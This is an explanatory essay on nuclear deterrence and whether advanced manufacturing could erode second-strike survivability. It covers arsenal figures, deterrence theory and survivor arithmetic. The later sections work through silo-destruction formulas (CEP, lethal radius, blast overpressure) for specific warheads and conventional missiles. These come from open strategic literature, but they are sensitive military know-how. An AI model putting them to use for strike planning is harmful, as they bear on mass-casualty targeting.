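# Nuclear deterrence and whether advanced manufacturing could undermine it

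## Nuclear deterrence and the production tools in question

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of dissuading another state from an attack, above all a nuclear one, by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. Deterrence is much older than nuclear weapons and works in two ways. A defender can convince an attacker that the attack will fail, which is called deterrence by denial, or that the attacker will lose more than it gains, which is called deterrence by punishment. Denial is normally more dependable because an army already in place is more credible than a threat to retaliate. With nuclear weapons, however, defenders had to rely on punishment. Eliason and Lynch explain in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm* that a defender could not let even a few warheads through, and that a defence able to stop every bomber and missile soon became prohibitively expensive.

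If countries A and B each have enough nuclear weapons to wreck the other's cities, A gains nothing by striking B's cities, because B can strike A's in return. Early writers on the subject imagined such an exchange, an interviewee told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, with A striking at nine o'clock and B three hours later. A has more reason to attack if it can destroy all of B's bombers and missiles, because B could not then retaliate. Strategists call this kind of targeting counterforce, and they call a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them a first strike. To deter A, B therefore needs a secure second strike, which is the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage, meaning harm so great that A's leaders judge no gain to be worth it.

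This is why the number of warheads that would survive an attack matters more than the total. Suppose B keeps 1,000 warheads at ten airfields that A has mapped. Ten or twenty accurate warheads could destroy them all. If B instead had only 100 warheads, but 40 were aboard a submarine that A could not find, A would have far more to fear. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, pressed this point on American planners in the late 1950s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 commentary on his work, said that a country must base its deterrent not on "what we have, but on what we would have left".

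When both countries have a secure second strike, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Each side's safety then depends on leaving the other's retaliatory force alone. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that if one side comes to believe the other could not retaliate, it has more reason to strike first. The other side can see this too, and may feel pressure to fire before it loses the chance. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by going first. Lesser conflicts still occur under MAD. By Eliason and Lynch's count, India and Pakistan have fought four times since both declared themselves nuclear powers in 1998. But nuclear weapons do seem to have deterred nuclear attacks on great powers and direct war between them.

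### How the weapons survive

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the United States has kept a "triad" of long-range nuclear forces since the early 1960s: land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. Each is hard to destroy for a different reason, so an attacker who found a way to destroy one would still face the other two.

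Most land-based missiles stand in silos, which are underground shafts of steel and concrete. An attacker knows where the silos are, but destroying one takes an accurate hit by a powerful warhead, and the attacker must do this hundreds of times. The United States has 400 silo-based missiles carrying one warhead each, so an attacker must use at least one warhead for every warhead it destroys.

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, and these road-mobile launchers survive by hiding. In a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described how crews hide the launchers under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or beneath heavy cloud. An attacker would have to find every launcher deep inside hostile territory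 and hit them all at nearly the same time. The United States has no such launchers, mainly because planners expected the public to object to nuclear missiles on the highway.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find, and Britain relies on them alone. The search area runs to tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic radiation, so searchers have to rely on sound, which travels through the ocean in complicated ways against a noisy background. Designers have developed propellers, hull coatings and machinery that make nuclear submarines so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well from the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were louder and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, it never came close to catching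 all of them at once, and a single missed submarine could have retaliated. Winter-Levy said a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. American submarines usually carry fewer. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual survey in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 20 missiles per boat with four or five warheads on each, or roughly 80 to 100 warheads.

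Bombers on the ground are easy to destroy, and the locations of their airfields are well known. They survive by taking off before an attack arrives, or by scattering to other airfields when a crisis begins. Unlike a missile, a bomber can turn back after it has been launched.

Bombers therefore depend on early warning, and in a sense silos do too. Infrared satellites detect the flare of a launch, and ground radars pick up the warheads later in their flight. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China. Within that time a government could choose to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors indicate an attack, so that the incoming warheads hit empty silos. This is dangerous because the sensors may be wrong and no one can recall a missile. To guard against error, Russia and the United States require two independent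 kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. China appears to be building a similar system. Kristensen and Korda report a US Department of Defense assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

Surviving weapons are useless unless someone can order their use. Nuclear command, control and communications is the network that carries warnings to leaders and orders to crews, and the American one has more than 150 separate systems. States protect it mostly by duplication, for example with airborne command posts and bunkers as much as 700 metres underground. Some have also prepared for losing it altogether. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear strike had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known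 as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack killed the leadership.

### The arsenals and the lapsed limits

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile includes these and warheads in storage, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

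| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

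Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Some of the table's figures are less certain than they look. The head of US Strategic Command puts Russia's stockpile at about 4,600, and the deployed figures for China and India are inferred. The growth of China's arsenal is better established than its current size. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) describes a force on pace to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030.

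The New START treaty capped the two largest nuclear arsenals until it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. It allowed the United States and Russia 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers each, and 1,550 accountable warheads on them (*U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a report for the US Congress). In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year without verification, and President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned the offer down, while Lewis writes that Washington never formally answered. Lewis's account fits better with the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, which found no sign of a reply before the deadline. Russia says it will stay within the limits as long as the United States does.

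On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or among all three countries. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) also quotes him as calling it rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons are appearing.

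So no treaty now stops the United States or Russia from building more, but both are finding it hard to build at all. Kristensen and Korda put the new American ICBM, Sentinel, at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. The new American missile submarine is about 17 months late, and Russia's heavy missile, Sarmat, more than eight years. Better machinery would not solve all of these problems, since the survey attributes Sentinel's to poor contractor performance and unrealistic estimates, and some of Russia's to sanctions and the war in Ukraine. But the pace of an arms race depends heavily on what industry can produce, and three technologies might change that.

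### Three ways of making things

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds a part layer by layer from a digital file. One common kind of machine spreads a thin bed of metal powder, melts one slice of the part with a laser, then spreads more powder and repeats. Conventional factories cut parts out of solid blocks or form them in moulds and dies, and each new design may need new tooling, while a printer needs only a new file. A printer can also make shapes, such as a rocket nozzle with cooling channels inside its walls, that would otherwise take many separate pieces. Aerospace companies already use the technology routinely. Other industries still have to supply the powders, the lasers and most of what goes into a finished weapon besides the printed parts.

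AI-run design and manufacturing exist only in part. The aim is for software to design the product, plan the production steps, direct the robots, and find and correct faults, while people do less and less of the work. Engineers already use AI in design, and a few highly automated plants run for long stretches with nobody on the floor. An AI-controlled industrial system that turns raw material into finished missiles and then expands itself is still a proposal. Its most important property would be its doubling time, which is how long it takes to double its own capacity. Ten doublings multiply output about a thousandfold. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, which gives rivals time to respond, but only ten months at one doubling a month.

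Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is still only a proposal. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, developed the idea in the 1980s, and older texts call it molecular manufacturing or molecular nanotechnology. Machines a few millionths of a millimetre across would hold reactive molecules in position and bond them one by one, building products in which every atom has a planned place. Living cells do something comparable when they assemble proteins, and physicists have moved single atoms with microscope tips since 1989, but no one has built a machine that makes useful objects this way. Advocates expect APM to produce very strong, light materials and cheap products. They also expect production capacity to double very quickly, because the machines could make more of themselves.

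### From the factory to the deterrent

These tools can threaten deterrence only through what they make, how much of it and how fast. A printer that makes missile casings at a tenth of the usual price neither helps locate a submarine nor supplies plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A shortage of these materials matters more to some states than to others. North Korea may have enough for about 90 warheads, while the United States, by Kristensen and Korda's account, stores nearly 20,000 plutonium cores from warheads at a single plant in Texas.

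The worrying products would be those that help an attacker find hidden launchers, cut the command network or shoot down the few missiles that survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that anyone could make submarines detectable throughout the ocean, partly because this would take an enormous number of underwater drones and perhaps millions of sensors. Better factories could help supply those quantities. But the defender can use the same factories and often needs simpler products, such as decoy trucks or loudspeakers that play recorded submarine noise.

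Much therefore depends on timing. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could end the stability that MAD has provided since the late 1950s. Lalwani and Winter-Levy, speaking to 80,000 Hours, expect countermeasures to keep up in most cases, though Lalwani conceded that a very fast take-off in AI "could really change the calculus". For production, the question is whether much better tools could let one state build enough of the right equipment, before its rivals adapt, to strike first and be confident of escaping unacceptable damage. A narrower question is whether early versions of those tools would be enough. The first working models of a new production technology are usually slow, limited in what they can make and dependent on outside supplies, and some analysts who take mature APM very seriously doubt that they would suffice.

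The evidence on either version is indirect. No state has tried a disarming strike on a nuclear-armed rival, and none can rehearse one fully. A state cannot practise attacking every enemy submarine at once, and, as Winter-Levy pointed out, testing malicious software on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a real attack. Governments hide the details that would settle many of the technical arguments, and in recent years they have published less about their arsenals. One of the three technologies does not exist, and another exists only in part. Analysts have had to rely on strike calculations, cost studies, measurements of today's printers and robots, paper designs, forecasts, earlier leaps in weaponry, and the choices people make in war games when given an apparent advantage.

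## Theory: what a new technology would have to do to end deterrence

The theory of nuclear deterrence began as a reply to the belief that the atomic bomb favoured whoever used it first. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb's design, called it a weapon for aggressors. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) argued that this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. An aggressor that did fear retaliation would expect to suffer more destruction, even in victory, than any defeated country ever had. Brodie concluded that the main purpose of armed forces was now to avert wars, and that the United States first had to make sure it could strike back. He thought a good chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack, or even the belief that there was a good chance, because what the attacker predicted mattered more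 than what would actually happen.

Brodie then looked for situations in which an attacker would have least to fear. One was a monopoly of the bomb, perhaps gained secretly in breach of a disarmament agreement. A single bomb on a capital city might also kill so many of a country's leaders that it could not organise resistance. Or one country might gain a long lead in the aircraft or rockets that carry the bombs, although Brodie expected such leads to matter less once every country had reached a certain level.

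By the late 1950s both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and many writers thought deterrence would hold automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the Americans only ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs, a Soviet attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter's original *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) argues in reply that the ten bombers would almost certainly never take off, because even in very strong shelters at ten separate places, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving the missiles aimed at it.

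Surviving an attack is only one of six requirements that Wohlstetter listed for a retaliating force. The force must also be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive an order, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and do enough damage despite shelters and evacuation. Because it must meet all six, an attacker can concentrate on whichever one the force seems least able to meet.

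In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back. He compared it to a Western gunfight, in which either man can kill the other but usually only one does, so both have a reason to draw early. If each were sure of living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain by hurrying.

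### Whether survival can be permanent

By the 1980s many scholars thought both superpowers had reached this condition permanently. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that nuclear weapons were distinctive because of "mutual kill", not overkill. Britain ended the Second World War poorer and weaker than it began, but still better off than if it had given in to Hitler. Jervis thought no country would be better off for having fought an all-out nuclear war. The destruction could also come within hours or days, leaving no time to negotiate once the damage became intolerable. The essay *Variable MADness* quotes Jervis's predictions of peace between the superpowers, few crises, and political outcomes that had little to do with who owned more weapons. This is the theory of the nuclear revolution, and all of it depends on neither side being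 able to prevent retaliation by striking first.

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, deny that this condition is permanent. They accept that a disarming strike was out of reach in the later decades of the Cold War, but say that better accuracy and sensors have since made one more likely to succeed. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center summary, describes three ways to protect an arsenal: hardening it, hiding it, and making it large. Accurate warheads undermine hardening, sensors undermine hiding, and arsenals have shrunk greatly since the Cold War. Lieber and Press expect the strongest states to keep survivable forces and weaker ones to struggle, but they do not say that deterrence is finished.

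Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue from history that the survival of nuclear forces depends on a continuing contest between hiding them and finding them. In the 1950s American intelligence was already choosing targets using interviews with more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, though most analysts at RAND assumed that the United States could not find Soviet bomber bases. The US Navy was later following Soviet submarines with the help of hydrophones on the seabed, even as submarines came to be seen as the weapons no one could find. The Soviet Union responded in the 1970s with longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay in home waters, where the hydrophones worked badly. The Americans then developed listening gear that ships could tow much closer to the submarines.

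Accounts differ on how well the hunters did. Lieber and Press write that during some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment, which contradicts Winter-Levy's account. Much of the record is still secret. Long and Green claim less, and take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular date. They also report that American planners in the 1980s aimed to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of Soviet mobile missiles in an attack. Meeting that standard would have been a remarkable feat of intelligence, and it would still have left the Soviet Union with a quarter or more of those missiles. The history shows that hidden weapons can become findable, but not that anyone has found enough of them to strike safely.

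### What an attacker would need

To end deterrence, a new technology would have to let an attacker strike first and be confident of escaping unacceptable damage. The attacker would need to be confident in advance that it could find the other side's weapons, destroy them almost simultaneously, prevent or outrun a launch on warning, and stop any weapons that survived.

Better factories could help with the search by making sensors cheaper. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) compare the French SPOT imaging satellites of the late 1980s with Planet's current SkySats. A SPOT satellite weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and could make out details about ten metres across. A SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and can make out details half a metre across. Planet's 21 SkySats pass over a given place about six times a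 day. The company plans to raise this to as many as 30, which would still leave gaps averaging 48 minutes, and the cameras cannot see through cloud or into tunnels. Small satellites also help the defender. Fetter and Sankaran expect large groups of them to replace the few big ones that now carry warnings and orders, which would make the command network harder to destroy.

An attacker that knows only roughly where a launcher is can still cover the whole area with nuclear explosions. Long and Green estimate that intercepted radio signals alone would have placed a Soviet launcher within an area several kilometres across, so an attacker would have had to barrage that area before the launcher drove away. A large supply of warheads can therefore partly make up for poor information. The number needed is high, though, and it rises with the square of the search area's radius, so doubling the radius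 quadruples the number of warheads.

Schelling noted that a larger attack is also easier to detect, so precautions that force an enemy to triple the size of its attack make that attack harder to slip past the warning system. If the defender launches its missiles on warning, the attacker hits empty silos however many warheads it has built. This is one reason Leitenberg (2026) treats a country's counterforce capability as depending on what the other side does, including whether it waits for the attack to land, rather than as a fixed amount.

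The attacker then has to be sure of its own estimates. Wohlstetter warned against taking much comfort from this requirement, because an attacker picks the moment and can study the defender's weaknesses for years. A defender's uncertainty about the accuracy of the enemy's missiles does not deter the enemy, who knows how accurate they are. But the owners of new weapons often don't know how well they will work either. Wohlstetter's colleagues reviewed early predictions for missiles and aircraft and found large errors, almost always on the optimistic side. The estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. Anyone planning a first strike with newly invented equipment would have to allow for errors like these in its performance, and could not test the whole plan beforehand.

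To upset a military balance, a state also has to learn how to use its new equipment. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy introduced in 1917 and then treated for years as a scouting aid for battleships. The American and Japanese navies saw that it could change naval warfare. Carriers upset the old balance only after someone had built enough of them and learned to use them.

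### Counting the survivors

A simple formula shows where production helps an attacker and where it does not. Let the defender have N weapons. The attacker fails to locate a share u of them and fires k warheads at each of the others. If each warhead has a chance s of destroying its target, a located weapon survives all k of them with probability (1 − s)^k. The expected number of survivors is:

N × (u + (1 − u) × (1 − s)^k)

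Suppose there are 300 weapons, the attacker cannot locate 10 per cent of them, and each warhead works 80 per cent of the time.

| Warheads per located weapon | Warheads fired | Hidden weapons left | Located weapons left | Total left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 270 | 30 | 54 | 84 |
| 2 | 540 | 30 | 11 | 41 |
| 3 | 810 | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 1,080 | 30 | fewer than 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 30 | almost none | 30 |

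More production raises k, which at first helps the attacker a great deal. A second warhead per target destroys another 43 weapons. A fourth destroys fewer than two, and the next six, which add 1,620 warheads to the attack, together destroy less than half a weapon. The 30 hidden weapons survive throughout, because production does not by itself lower u. If the attacker could halve u to 5 per cent, two warheads per target would leave about 26 survivors, fewer than any number of warheads could leave while 10 per cent stayed hidden.

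The average can also make a strike look safer than it is. Suppose the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 300 weapons. On average three survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.98 per cent chance of destroying each one.

Mass production could achieve even that if the attacker had located every weapon. With u at zero, six warheads per target, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, would destroy every target about 98 times in 100. The attack would take 1,800 warheads, roughly what the United States and Russia each have deployed today. Abundant production is therefore most dangerous when a state has already found its targets. Published strike models use estimates for real arsenals instead of these round numbers, but they must also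 distinguish between hitting weapons and finding them.

Missile defence reduces the surviving force in much the same way. If 30 missiles with one warhead each survive and the defence stops 90 per cent of warheads, three get through on average. A defence that stopped 99 per cent would still let at least one through about a quarter of the time. The cost of building such a defence, and the cost to the other side of defeating it, are separate questions.

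### Failures in common

These calculations assume that every shot succeeds or fails independently, but real failures often have a common cause. If the silos are stronger than the attacker believes, the fourth warhead will probably fail for the same reason as the first three. Warheads or guidance units built by the thousand from one digital design would all share any flaw in it. Extra shots then help less than the formula predicts, and in the worst case an attacker expecting 30 survivors could face nearly 300.

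A common failure can also stop all of the defender's surviving weapons at once. Suppose 30 weapons survive, but the attack has a 90 per cent chance of cutting off the leaders who could order their use. The defender retaliates with three weapons on average, as in the earlier example of 300 weapons with a 99 per cent kill chance against each. But the attacker now has a 90 per cent chance of escaping retaliation altogether, compared with about 5 per cent in that example. An attack on the command network can therefore neutralise weapons the attacker has never found, which more warheads cannot do.

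Long and Green repeat a claim that American intelligence once discovered a way to stop the Soviet high command from sending orders to its missiles, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed this weakness at some point. A secret advantage is hard to rely on, since the attacker may not know whether it still works until the war has begun. Defenders can also give commanders in the field authority to fire without an order, or build an automatic system like the Soviet Perimeter. Both reduce the danger posed by a loss of command but make an unauthorised or accidental launch more likely.

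Efforts to locate weapons also tend to succeed or fail for many weapons at once. Breaking one code may reveal dozens of mobile launchers, and a new class of quiet submarine may hide a whole fleet again. The share u can therefore change suddenly, and an attacker who misjudges it will be wrong about many weapons.

### How many survivors are enough to deter

In the worked example, firing four warheads at each target instead of one cuts the number of surviving weapons from 84 to about 30. Whether this ends deterrence depends on how much retaliation the attacker will accept. If deterrence requires 50 surviving weapons, a second warhead per target is enough to end it, but if it requires only 20, no amount of production will end it without better intelligence.

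The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that very few surviving weapons would be enough to deter an attack. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes his view that a small second-strike force is equivalent to a large one. On this view, the 30 remaining weapons deter as well as the 84, since no leader would trade even a few cities for a victory. Brodie's remark that a good chance of retaliation is sufficient supports a similar conclusion. Schelling's illustrations, however, required at least 100 surviving missiles for an adequate reply.

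American strategists of the late 1950s often wanted a wide margin of deterrent strength. Air & Space Forces Magazine said in 1959 that it must be "overwhelming — not marginal". Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, asked whether it was enough to guarantee what they called small damage, such as 10 million Russian dead. Wohlstetter had already observed that the Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered extremely well. He added that shelters could reduce the deaths from an attack. Five half-megaton weapons of the accuracy then expected might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000. With strong blast shelters it would take about 60, and with shelters deep in rock perhaps more than a thousand. Cheap and rapid construction could therefore help an attacker to withstand retaliation as well as to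 strike. However, more accurate modern missiles would reduce the benefit, and survivors would still have lost their city.

Jervis thought the damage from a nuclear war should be compared with what the war was supposed to gain, rather than with the damage to the other side. He quoted a 1972 White House memorandum that defined sufficient forces as those that would leave the United States in discernibly better shape than the Soviet Union after a nuclear war. A country could meet that standard and still bitterly regret having fought. Jervis also doubted that societies or economies could recover as the defeated countries did after 1945, and thought that even a leader willing to risk half the population might hesitate to destroy everything the nation had treasured.

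The Soviet losses are weaker evidence than Wohlstetter suggested. They show what a society can survive, but Soviet leaders did not choose them for some gain. Germany had invaded, and the alternative was conquest. Wohlstetter's stronger argument is that deterrence depends on how leaders compare risks. A leader who expects peace to continue has almost nothing to gain from a strike that costs several cities, but one who expects a nuclear attack within hours, or the collapse of the state, might see the same loss as the lesser evil. So there may be no fixed number of surviving weapons that always deters. In theory, a few dozen look ample in calm times but less certain to deter in a desperate crisis. How leaders have behaved in real crises and in war games is better evidence on this than the arithmetic.

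### Weakening deterrence without ending it

A new technology could make war more likely without bringing anyone to the threshold. RAND analysts once defined first-strike stability as the likelihood that no one launches a large nuclear attack over a long period, such as the next 100 years, so stability by their definition is a matter of degree. Chyba divides the broader idea of strategic stability into crisis stability and arms race stability. He includes in crisis stability the risk that leaders use nuclear weapons because of false information or a breakdown in command.

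Schelling showed how a crisis could turn into a war that neither side wanted. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling turned this into a game in which peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Catching the other side unprepared is worth h, and being caught unprepared is worth −h. As long as h is below 1, both sides prefer peace to a successful surprise attack. Each side also has a probability P of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality.

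Schelling found a sharp threshold, where he had expected the fears to feed on each other and gradually raise the risk of war. Both sides hold back if P is below 1 − h for each of them, but both attack if it is above 1 − h for even one. When h is 0.5, peace survives as long as each side puts the chance of an irrational attack by the other below 50 per cent. If a new weapon raises h to 0.9, that chance must stay below 10 per cent. A surprise attack is still worse than peace for both sides at 0.9, so deterrence in the ordinary sense has not ended, but much less suspicion is enough to start a war. The numbers are only illustrative, and Schelling assumed that both players know P, which real governments do not. The model also implies that a country may gain by improving its enemy's warning system at its own expense, since an enemy that cannot be surprised has less reason to shoot first.

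Schelling also worked out what happens when both sides build more missiles. He supposed that an attacker must leave the enemy with fewer than 100 missiles, and that each of the attacker's missiles has an even chance of destroying one. The attacker then needs just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. So if the defender quadruples its force from 200 to 800, the attacker needs twelve times as many missiles as before. When both have large forces, neither has to panic if it falls a little behind. If both sides got better factories at the same time, this effect would favour the defender.

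The advantage shrinks as missiles improve. Lieber and Press estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. At 90 per cent, an attacker could cut 800 missiles to 100 with about 780 warheads. Schelling also assumed that the attacker fires everything at once, without checking which targets it has hit. If it could check after each round and fire again only at the surviving missiles, it would need about 1,400 warheads instead of 2,400, even with the 50 per cent chance of success that Schelling assumed. But this requires the surviving missiles to stay in their silos between rounds, which is a strong assumption. These changes affect hidden weapons less. As long as 10 per cent of the force stays hidden, every ten weapons the defender adds leave one more that the attacker cannot target.

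Fear of vulnerability can do harm even when it is wrong. Brodie's point about predictions applies here too, because a state that thinks its weapons will soon be useless may act on that belief. Long and Green expect such a state to disperse its forces, raise their readiness or let local commanders decide when to fire. A rival might interpret any of these steps as preparation for an attack. Chyba therefore warns that even a very imperfect version of a new technology might upset stability.

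Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that people often overrate a technology when it is new and underrate it later, once it has improved. If so, early tools might cause alarm well before they could do what people feared. Horowitz thinks a government that trusts its second strike has little reason to take risks with automation, while one that doubts it may hand more decisions to machines to react faster.

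The effect on deterrence also depends on what rivals can see. Chyba notes that developing even a barely credible missile defence requires tests that other major powers can observe, while advances in AI or cyber weapons may stay secret until someone uses them. Production tools probably fall in between. A satellite can photograph a new factory or a row of interceptor silos, but it cannot show how quickly the factory could switch from making trucks to making missiles. A cautious rival would have to plan for the faster estimate.

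## Calculations of a disarming first strike

To calculate the result of a disarming strike, analysts estimate the chance that one warhead destroys one silo, repeat this for every weapon an attacker could locate, and count the weapons that survive. The chance of destroying a silo, which is an input to the survivor formula, depends on the warhead's explosive power, its accuracy and the strength of the silo. For trucks and submarines, analysts must first estimate whether the attacker can find the target, which makes their results much rougher.

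### Destroying a silo

Analysts express a warhead's accuracy as its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half of all shots land. They compare this with the lethal radius (LR), the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. The chance that one warhead succeeds is:

1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

A warhead has a 50 per cent chance of landing close enough to destroy its target if its lethal radius equals its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of warheads are expected to land. The chance rises to 94 per cent if the lethal radius is twice the CEP.

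To find the lethal radius, Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, starts from a standard approximation for the peak pressure of a nuclear blast wave:

P = 3,300 × (Y/r³) + 192 × √(Y/r³)

Here P is the pressure in pounds per square inch (psi), Y is the explosive yield in megatons and r is the distance in thousands of feet. The analyst sets P to the highest pressure the silo can withstand and solves for r.

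One of Snyder's cases is the W76-1, a 90-kiloton warhead carried by American Trident submarine missiles. Snyder gives it a CEP of 90 metres and rates Russian and Chinese silos at 1,500 psi. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives a lethal radius of about 183 metres and a 94 per cent chance of success. Snyder's own answer is 89 per cent, because the 1,500 psi rating assumes a one-megaton explosion, whose blast wave lasts longer. A smaller warhead needs a higher peak pressure to shake the missile in its silo as violently. Raising the rating to roughly 2,200 psi to account for this shortens the lethal radius to about 160 metres and gives the same 89 per cent.

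The method omits many factors, including differences in soil and groundwater between silos. Because of these differences, some silos would survive an explosion inside the lethal radius and others would be destroyed by one outside it. The US Defense Intelligence Agency uses a more gradual damage curve for this reason. Snyder reports that the two methods give similar results, although some scholars find that the simpler one predicts slightly fewer surviving silos.

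Under these formulas, halving the CEP helps an attacker as much as firing four times as many warheads or making each one eight times as powerful. Figures in the Belfer Center summary of Lieber and Press's work imply that an attacker using the American submarine-launched warhead of 1985 would have needed about 24 independent shots at each silo to match the 90 per cent chance of destroying it with a single shot today. In theory, a factory that made warheads at one twenty-fourth of the cost would have had the same effect, but better guidance achieved it without any extra plutonium.

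A new fuze accounts for part of this gain. *Burst Height Compensating Super Fuze* (2017) explains that an explosion anywhere within a certain volume above a silo will destroy the silo. An ordinary warhead that flies slightly too far passes through this volume and explodes beyond the silo without destroying it, but the new fuze detonates the warhead while it is still inside the volume. Once such a fuze has been designed, an electronics factory can mass-produce it for existing warheads.

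The results are no more reliable than the estimate of missile accuracy. In 1976 Paul Nitze, an American official and arms negotiator, used formulas like these to argue that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy America's land-based missiles in a first strike. Critics quickly found that he had left out important factors. Snyder writes that it later emerged that American officials had exaggerated what Soviet missiles could do.

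### Silos and conventional missiles

Snyder mainly asks whether missiles without nuclear warheads could do the same job, since a factory could make thousands of them without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Snyder studied versions of two American cruise missiles that burrow into the ground before exploding: the Tomahawk, launched from ships and submarines, and the JASSM, launched from aircraft. In the cruise missile ranges below, the low end combines a CEP of four metres with Snyder's lowest estimate of the missile's lethality, and the high end combines a CEP of two metres with the highest estimate.

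| Weapon | CEP | Chance against a 1,500 psi silo | Chance against a 2,000 psi silo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trident W76-1 (90 kilotons) | 90 m | 89% | 84% |
| Minuteman III W87 (300 kilotons) | 120 m | 96% | 92% |
| Trident W88 (455 kilotons) | 90 m | nearly 100% | 99% |
| Tomahawk (conventional) | 2–4 m | 80% to nearly 100% | 59% to nearly 100% |
| JASSM (conventional) | 2–4 m | 59–99% | 35–98% |

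In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) are more doubtful about conventional weapons, although they think accuracy has transformed nuclear ones. The most powerful conventional bomb in the American arsenal explodes with the force of three to five tons of TNT, against about 300 tons for the weakest American nuclear weapon. They argue that a conventional weapon must therefore hit a hardened target directly, and that jamming or bad weather could make it miss. Snyder calculates that a near miss can be enough, because a Tomahawk exploding underground is lethal over an area roughly 8 to 13 times that of the silo's cover. But Lieber and Press's worry about jamming is still partly justified. By the CEP formula, a JASSM with a 98 per cent chance of destroying an American silo at a CEP of two metres would have only about a 62 per cent chance at four metres,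 if nothing else changed.

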